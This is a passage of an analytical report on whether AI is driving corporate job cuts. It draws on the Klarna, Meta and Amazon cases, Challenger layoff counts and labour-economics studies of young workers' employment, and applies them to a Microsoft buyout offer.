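Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a company that reduced its staff too far. It stopped most hiring in 2023, and in early 2024 it said an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

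Klarna reversed only a small part of the change, although people often cite the reversal as proof that AI could not do the work. It recruited for flexible, remote support jobs while its total workforce kept shrinking, to below 3,000 by late 2025. Many of its support agents worked for outside contractors, so the 700 jobs in the announcement are not simply a portion of the 2,100 that disappeared from its own payroll.

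Other employers have also reversed job cuts. Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, found that three in ten employers had eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back. The figure doesn't show how many positions each employer restored, so an employer that cut 50 jobs and restored two would count the same as one that restored all 50.

Klarna shrank mostly without layoffs, by not replacing people who resigned. Microsoft could treat the vacancies from the October offer in the same way.

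### Meta: offsetting other investments

Meta came closest to saying that it was cutting staff to pay for AI infrastructure. When it announced in April 2026 that it would cut about a tenth of its staff, its head of human resources told employees that the cuts would help the company run more efficiently and offset its other investments. The largest of these investments by far were data centers and chips. At the start of the year, Meta had forecast capital expenditure of at least $115 billion for 2026.

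The cuts could pay for very little of Meta's capital expenditure. If each of the 8,000 employees cost $400,000 a year, which is a generous guess, the company would save $3.2 billion a year, or less than 3% of that spending. By the autumn, its free cash flow had turned negative despite the cuts.

Meta openly said its cuts would help fund its spending, though they would cover only a few percent of it. This weakens the objection that the savings from 3,000 departures at Microsoft are too small, next to its spending on data centers, to have been the motive for its offer. Executives may want to slow the growth of costs, or show investors some restraint, even when the savings are far smaller than the spending. Still, Microsoft had much less need to do this than Meta, since its free cash flow was positive and its margin was rising.

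Brad Conger, chief investment officer of the investment firm Hirtle Callaghan, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't accept that AI was already doing everyone's jobs. He thought companies were tightening labor costs, their biggest expense, to make up for what they spent on AI. His own firm had bought five AI products in six months and found them better at "little functions".

Even Meta may have cut staff partly because it thought it could manage with fewer people, and not only because it needed the money. In January its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that individual, very talented people were finishing projects that used to need big teams.

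### Amazon: neither money nor AI

In October 2025 Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the reason was culture. He said the decision was not really about finances and was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". Jassy thought Amazon had built up too many layers of management. According to Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years*, the company wanted to operate like "the world's largest startup".

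Jassy had sounded different four months earlier, when he told staff in a June memo quoted by Dataversity that as Amazon introduced more AI, it would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of work. The announcement of the October cuts also described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet and a reason to be organized more leanly.

These statements can be consistent. A company that expects AI to change its work in two years might remove managers now to adapt faster, even though AI has not yet taken over any of their work. Nadella's explanation of Microsoft's offer is similar. But Jassy's denial covered only the present, and in January 2026 Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs. Coleman's statement that AI was not replacing the jobs Microsoft cut in July was just as narrow.

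### Counting the reasons that employers give

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of job cuts announced by US employers. Its count is the most widely quoted measure of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. For November 2026, the latest month, the firm counted 75,321 cuts (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers cited AI for 20,992 of them, or 28% (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). They cited market and economic conditions most often, for 33%.

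| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose 160% from the first 11 months of 2025, but total cuts fell 41%. Much of that fall came from the federal government, which had cut nearly 300,000 jobs the year before. Even without government jobs, the total fell by a little under a quarter, so if AI was causing more layoffs, the drop in layoffs from other causes was larger than that increase.

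The firm collects company announcements and the layoff notices that employers file with state labor departments, then sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gave. It does not check whether the reason is true. Its totals count announced cuts. According to CME Group's notes on the data, these may include vacant or planned positions, and some may never happen.

Challenger counts all the cuts in a multi-year plan at once. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly because of AI, Human Resources Director reported. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 announced cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, so the plan probably accounts for most of them. If Challenger attributed all of the plan's cuts to AI, they could make up as much as three-quarters of the month's AI total, although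 many of the affected employees will keep their jobs for years.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas also has to decide which job cuts to class as AI. Its *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) describes two cases from that month. Visa announced a 7% staff cut as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger classed the cuts as AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, which the hospital's leaders called misleading. Challenger put those jobs in a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

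The choice between these categories can make a large difference to the AI total. IT Brew (2025) reported that by mid-2025 Challenger had attributed only 75 of that year's cuts to AI and about 20,000 to technological updates. By the end of the year the AI count had reached 54,836, while the count for technological updates, which may involve AI, had barely risen, to 20,219. AI tools did not improve enough in those months to explain such a jump, so employers must also have become much more willing to name AI.

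The biggest problem with applying the AI category to the Microsoft dispute is that it doesn't separate cuts made because AI can do the work from cuts made to pay for AI. In May, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, wrote that technology companies were often citing their spending on AI, and that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for them was going to AI. A company like Block and a company like Meta could therefore both add to the same total.

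Challenger puts buyouts in their own category, which had 9,819 cuts from January to July. It evidently did not count Microsoft's 60,000 eligible employees as job cuts, since its October total for all US employers was 43,994. If 3,000 people leave Microsoft because of AI, Challenger's AI figures may not include any of them.

### What employers tell the government

Large employers in New York State must file a public notice before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the form has included a box to tick if technological innovation or automation was a reason. By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and none had ticked the box.

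Over roughly the same period, employers across the country attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI in their announcements. The two records are not strictly comparable, because New York's covers one state and many of the companies that cited AI are in California. Still, zero out of 160 is surprisingly low if AI was even a minor cause of many layoffs.

One explanation is that companies use AI as an excuse in public but hesitate to repeat it on an official form. Another is that lawyers fill in the form and see no benefit in ticking a box that might attract reporters, unions or regulators. An employer could also reason that a reorganization caused the layoffs, even if automation prompted the reorganization.

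These notices won't settle the question for Microsoft, because the October offer may not produce any. The rules cover layoffs, and people who accept a buyout generally leave voluntarily.

### Reasons to exaggerate AI's role, and reasons to hide it

Critics use the term "AI washing" for crediting AI with cuts that a company made for other reasons. By saying that AI has made it more productive, a company can avoid admitting that it hired too many people and suggest that it is ahead of its competitors. The explanation may also appeal to investors. Block's share price rose 24% in after-hours trading on the day it announced its cuts, according to PYMNTS's *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M*, though investors may have been pleased about the lower costs whatever the reason.

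Some companies also sell the technology they credit for their job cuts. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer support, so its layoffs can serve as evidence that the product works. Block has begun selling the AI tools it built for its own staff, 商傳媒 reported, so it now has a similar interest. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public while it described how much work its AI assistant did.

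Economists have also found reasons for doubt. Elena Magrini of the labor market analytics firm Lightcast said her firm was not seeing AI replace workers en masse in labor data (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). That evidence covers the whole economy, though, so a particular company could still be telling the truth about its own cuts.

Companies also have reasons to play down AI's role in job cuts. At Montefiore, admitting that AI had replaced the nurses would have required the hospital to meet union leaders under its new contract. Staff who hear that AI is replacing their colleagues may look for other jobs or resist the tools their employer wants them to use, and politicians may respond with new rules. Challenger attributed only 4,600 job cuts to AI between May 2023 and January 2024, and some commentators thought companies were hiding the true number for fear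 of a backlash, according to Fortune (2024).

Andy Challenger said that naming AI as the reason for cuts can win over investors but drive away current and prospective employees. He said companies had gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively, and he expects them to become more careful again as governments start to regulate.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these incentives can distort the evidence. Suppose 100 companies cut staff, and AI is the main cause at 30 of them. Of those 30, 60% say so and the rest give another reason. Of the other 70, 20% blame AI anyway:

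| | Company blames AI | Company gives another reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the main cause | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Something else is the main cause | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

In this example, 32 companies say they are cutting staff mainly because of AI, which is close to the true number of 30. The total is nearly right only because 14 of those companies are exaggerating AI's role, while 12 of the 68 that give another reason, or about 18%, are cutting mainly because of AI. A company's denial therefore lowers the chance that AI is the main cause from 30% to 18%, which is weak evidence.

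It is hard to know whether Microsoft would credit AI for job cuts or play down its role. It sells Copilot as a way to get more done with the same staff, so claiming that AI let it manage with fewer people could help sales. But its customers' employees also have to use Copilot, and many would be less enthusiastic about a tool they associated with layoffs. Microsoft also faces accusations of destroying jobs, and it wants to keep most of the 60,000 people who received the offer.

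Microsoft publishes detailed accounts of how much 11 developers can build with AI agents, but tells reporters that AI is not driving its buyouts. Selling AI to businesses does not by itself explain this caution, because Salesforce sells it too and was far blunter about its own cuts. Microsoft may be more worried about morale or politics, or AI may have played a smaller part in its decision.

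## What studies show about AI and employment

Economists can partly get around employers' mixed motives by studying payroll records instead of announcements. If AI is replacing workers, employment should be falling in jobs AI can do compared with jobs it can't. In the United States and France, companies have hired fewer young people into jobs AI can do, but there is little sign that AI is pushing out people who already have those jobs. This makes AI less likely to be the main cause of Microsoft's offer, which is open only to existing staff.

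### How researchers measure AI exposure

Most of these studies rank occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. For a widely used ranking published in *Science* in 2024, Eloundou and colleagues broke each occupation into tasks and had human reviewers and OpenAI's GPT-4 judge whether a chatbot could at least halve the time each task takes. In the most common version of the score, a task counts fully if a chatbot alone could do this, and half if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks, of which four count fully, four count half and two don't count, would score 0.6.

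We can't tell from the score whether an employer will need fewer people, because that also depends on demand for the work. The ratings were made before AI agents could work alone for hours.

Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks that people give its Claude models. It separates requests for Claude to do a task from requests for help with one.

### The 19% gap for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known study of AI exposure and jobs. It uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026.

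Researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people working in the two most exposed groups at the start, there were about 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

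Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the same two exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly asked Claude to do the work for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly asked it for help. This may be because AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from years of practice.

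### What the gap says about total jobs

The relative gap of 19% compares how young people's employment changed in exposed jobs and in all others, so it doesn't measure how many jobs have disappeared. The gap would also be 19% if their employment had grown by 10% in exposed jobs and by 36% in all others.

The gap could also open without any overall loss of jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten who would have become programmers or accountants become nurses or electricians instead, the numbers change to 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although all 200 people are still working.

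In the ADP sample, growth in other jobs nearly made up for the losses. About 57% of employed 22- to 25-year-olds were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in those groups and a 10% rise in the other groups would leave total employment for the age group about 2% lower.

The effect on total employment was much smaller still. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the fall in their employment in exposed jobs amounted to at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the same period, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

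*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a similar example from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. The number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed, but it had fallen well behind when compared with other jobs and with older workers.

The size of the gap also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment growth in the ADP sample was 13 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, which is run by the government and much larger, the difference was only two points, and too uncertain to rule out zero. ADP's sample leans toward large firms, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to smaller companies outside the sample.

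The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the difference was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the government survey. Microsoft belongs to this part of the economy, so the sources' disagreement about the national total matters less for a company like it.

### Do employers that use AI hire fewer people?

Studies that compare occupations can't show whether the employers hiring fewer young people are the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and human resources staff. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that did not.

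A Danish study found that AI had no effect on pay or hours by December 2024, with estimates precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark too, but employers that encouraged AI use were not driving the decline.

At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided training and their own chatbots, 19% of workers said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. But 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

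The main weakness of the Danish study is that its records end in December 2024, before companies had coding agents like those behind Copilot Cowork. The comparison group also included AI users, which would make any effect of AI harder to detect. About 40% of workers had tried chatbots at work even where their employer did nothing to support it.

By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that US firms adopting generative AI fell behind other firms in junior employment from early 2023, as they slowed their hiring of juniors. They used résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work.

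This method misses firms that buy AI tools without hiring a specialist to introduce them. Firms that do hire one may also differ in other ways. For example, a company that is already reorganizing might both recruit AI specialists and take on fewer graduates.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because hiring someone to build AI into a company's operations is a bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. Microsoft has made that bigger commitment and more, so the US result is probably the better guide to AI's effect there. It suggests that Microsoft would hire fewer junior workers.

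*Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, compares both occupations and firms in France. It found that since late 2022, employers had cut permanent hires of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But firms that said they used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. The study found the fall in hiring by comparing occupations, so it doesn't show that heavy AI users caused it.

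### Canada's weak job market for young people

Young people in Canada are having trouble finding many kinds of work. A Statistics Canada study published in November 2026 found little evidence that AI was responsible, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

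That comparison weakens the claim that AI is causing youth unemployment in general, but it can't rule out an effect in a few occupations. For example, if weak consumer spending reduces hiring in shops and AI reduces it in accounting, young people will have trouble finding work in both.

Teenagers have been hit hardest, with unemployment above 20% by mid-2026 (Royer and Tapp, 2026, *The Weakest Link*). AI is unlikely to be the main reason, because few teenagers would have worked in AI-exposed jobs such as accounting or programming.

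An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Its results for programmers look more like the American ones. According to a summary on the Canadian website redim.ca, employment in jobs that involve a lot of coding grew overall, mostly among people aged 30 to 49, but stagnated among those under 30.

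### Fewer hires, not more exits

Employment in an occupation can fall because fewer people start or because more people leave. Most of the studies that separate the two find a change in hiring:

| Study | Hiring | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | Young people's hiring rate fell more in exposed jobs | Young people's exit rate fell at least as much in exposed jobs |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Young people's permanent hires fell more in exposed jobs | Contract terminations fell |
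| Bank of Canada | Unemployed people had more trouble finding exposed jobs | Exit rates stayed about equal in exposed and other jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | No difference at workplaces that encouraged chatbots | No difference at workplaces that encouraged chatbots |

An Irish government report also found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring and not by displacing existing workers, Gizmodo reported.

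Employers have good reasons to cut hiring before they cut staff. Leaving a job unadvertised avoids the severance, legal risk and lower morale that come with a layoff. Existing employees also know how the company works, and AI is worse at replacing that knowledge than at replacing what a new graduate learned at university.

Some evidence points the other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of unemployment insurance claims in California, by Hyman and colleagues, that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. California has many technology companies, so the finding may be more relevant to Microsoft than a national average.

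### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

Technology companies had several reasons besides AI to hire less after 2022, and most of those reasons arose at about the same time as ChatGPT. Researchers have to rule them out before they can attribute the drop in hiring to AI.

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. When borrowing becomes expensive, companies cut projects that won't earn money for years, and software companies have many of those. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and then fell sharply. They argue that the later drop in employment resulted from this hiring slowdown, because companies were no longer replacing everyone who left.

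Over-hiring during the pandemic could have had the same effect. Companies expanded quickly when people moved much of their work, shopping and entertainment online, then found they had more staff than they needed. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations boomed in 2020, rising about 13 percentage points above its pre-pandemic level relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain by over-hiring, because the decline continued for more than three years after relative employment had returned to its pre-pandemic level.

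A 2022 change in tax law also gave US companies a strong reason to hire fewer developers. They could no longer deduct the full cost of software research in the year they paid for it, and had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States. Suppose a small company earns $1 million from software and pays its developers $1 million. It has made no profit, but under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year. It would owe 21% tax on the remaining $900,000, or $189,000.

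Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, yet the gap for young workers widened from 15% to 19% over the following year. Companies may respond slowly to a tax change, but if the tax rule had been the main cause, the gap would probably at least have stopped growing.

The tax rule and over-hiring at technology companies should also affect programmers and technology firms most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate barely changed when they left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms.

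Offshoring is harder to rule out because the jobs companies can move abroad are often the ones AI can do. If an employee in Seattle can work from home, someone in Bangalore may be able to do the same job for less. This overlap also affects the French results. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) put the drop in junior hiring for office jobs at 28% and noted that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate.

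Young people's employment also grew more slowly in jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also tested several of these explanations statistically, by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth:

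| What the researchers accounted for | Difference in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote job advertisements and college degrees together | 8.0 |

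Interest rates make almost no difference, though the measure may not capture the 2022 increases well. It relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, like construction. The gap kept growing after rates stopped rising and began to fall, which is a better argument against rates as the explanation.

It is less clear how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that it accounted for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with the ADP records and still found an effect of AI exposure.

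Education is the biggest problem for the claim that AI is responsible. Comparing only jobs with similar shares of graduates halves the difference, and the estimate is no longer statistically significant after also accounting for interest rates and remote work. The data can't show which of two explanations is right. Something else may be hurting young graduates, such as schooling they missed during the pandemic, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

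I think AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some exposed jobs, because the decline has lasted so long and is strongly correlated with the use of AI to automate work. But the effect could easily be half as large as the headline figure.

### AI use or AI spending?

None of these studies directly separates jobs lost because AI does the work from jobs cut to pay for AI. They measure whether an occupation is exposed to AI or whether an employer uses it. Only a handful of companies are building data centers on Microsoft's scale, which is too few for a statistical comparison.

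In the US results, the gap for young workers hardly shrinks when technology firms are excluded. Most of the companies building large data centers are technology firms, so spending on data centers can't explain most of the gap. A wholesaler or an insurance company that hires fewer junior clerks isn't doing so to fund data centers, though it may be saving money for AI subscriptions.

Employment in information technology is falling in both France and the United States, although digital investment is contributing less to growth in France, according to INSEE's *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026). If companies were cutting technology jobs only to pay for AI infrastructure, we would expect most of the decline to be in the United States. But this rough comparison of two countries can't rule out a shared cause, such as over-hiring during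 the pandemic.

Microsoft's motives are hard to infer from either comparison because the company both uses AI heavily and spends heavily on building it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's method would have the same difficulty with a company like this. A firm that recruits AI specialists starts using AI and spending money on it at the same time, so either could explain why it hires fewer juniors.

### What this means for Microsoft's offer

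The October offer looks quite different from the pattern in these studies. Where AI seems to have an effect, employers hire fewer people in their early twenties. Microsoft is paying existing employees, including general managers and some vice presidents, to leave. In the US data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in jobs exposed to AI was still growing in June 2026.

Microsoft's slower hiring fits the studies much better than the buyouts do.

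The fall in exits also suggests a reason for the offer unrelated to what AI can do. Companies usually rely on resignations to shrink or change their workforce, but people resign less when other employers aren't hiring. Suppose 10% of Microsoft's 223,000 employees normally leave each year, and a weak job market lowers this to 8% (both percentages are hypothetical). About 4,500 fewer people would leave each year, which is more than the number Microsoft expects to take the offer. Paying people to leave would partly make up for the missing resignations. Exit rates have fallen across the US economy since 2022, and Microsoft may well have seen the same thing.

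All this weakens the case that AI is displacing the people who leave, but there are several reasons it doesn't refute it.

An average can hide large effects at a few companies. If AI led ten of 100 equal-sized companies to cut a tenth of their staff while the other 90 grew by 1.1%, total employment would hardly change. A study of all 100 would find no widespread job losses, even though AI had caused the cuts at those ten. Microsoft is more likely than most companies to make such cuts because it has earlier access to AI tools and more engineers who know how to use them.

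The October offer may also be too small for such studies to detect. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates are unusually precise, but they rule out only effects on pay and hours larger than 2%, and Microsoft expects to lose less than 2% of its staff.

The difference between hiring less and paying people to leave can also be smaller than it looks. Suppose a finance team of 50 needs only 48 people because of AI. It can wait for two people to resign or pay two to leave now, without replacing them in either case. The team ends up the same size for the same reason, but researchers would see normal exits followed by fewer hires in the first case and extra exits in the second.

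Finally, companies can act on what they expect AI to do, as Amazon may have done. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, which Genre and Parpais describe, firms expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. But in a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) described in May, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. If Microsoft made the offer because of what it expects AI to do, no study of past employment could detect that motive.
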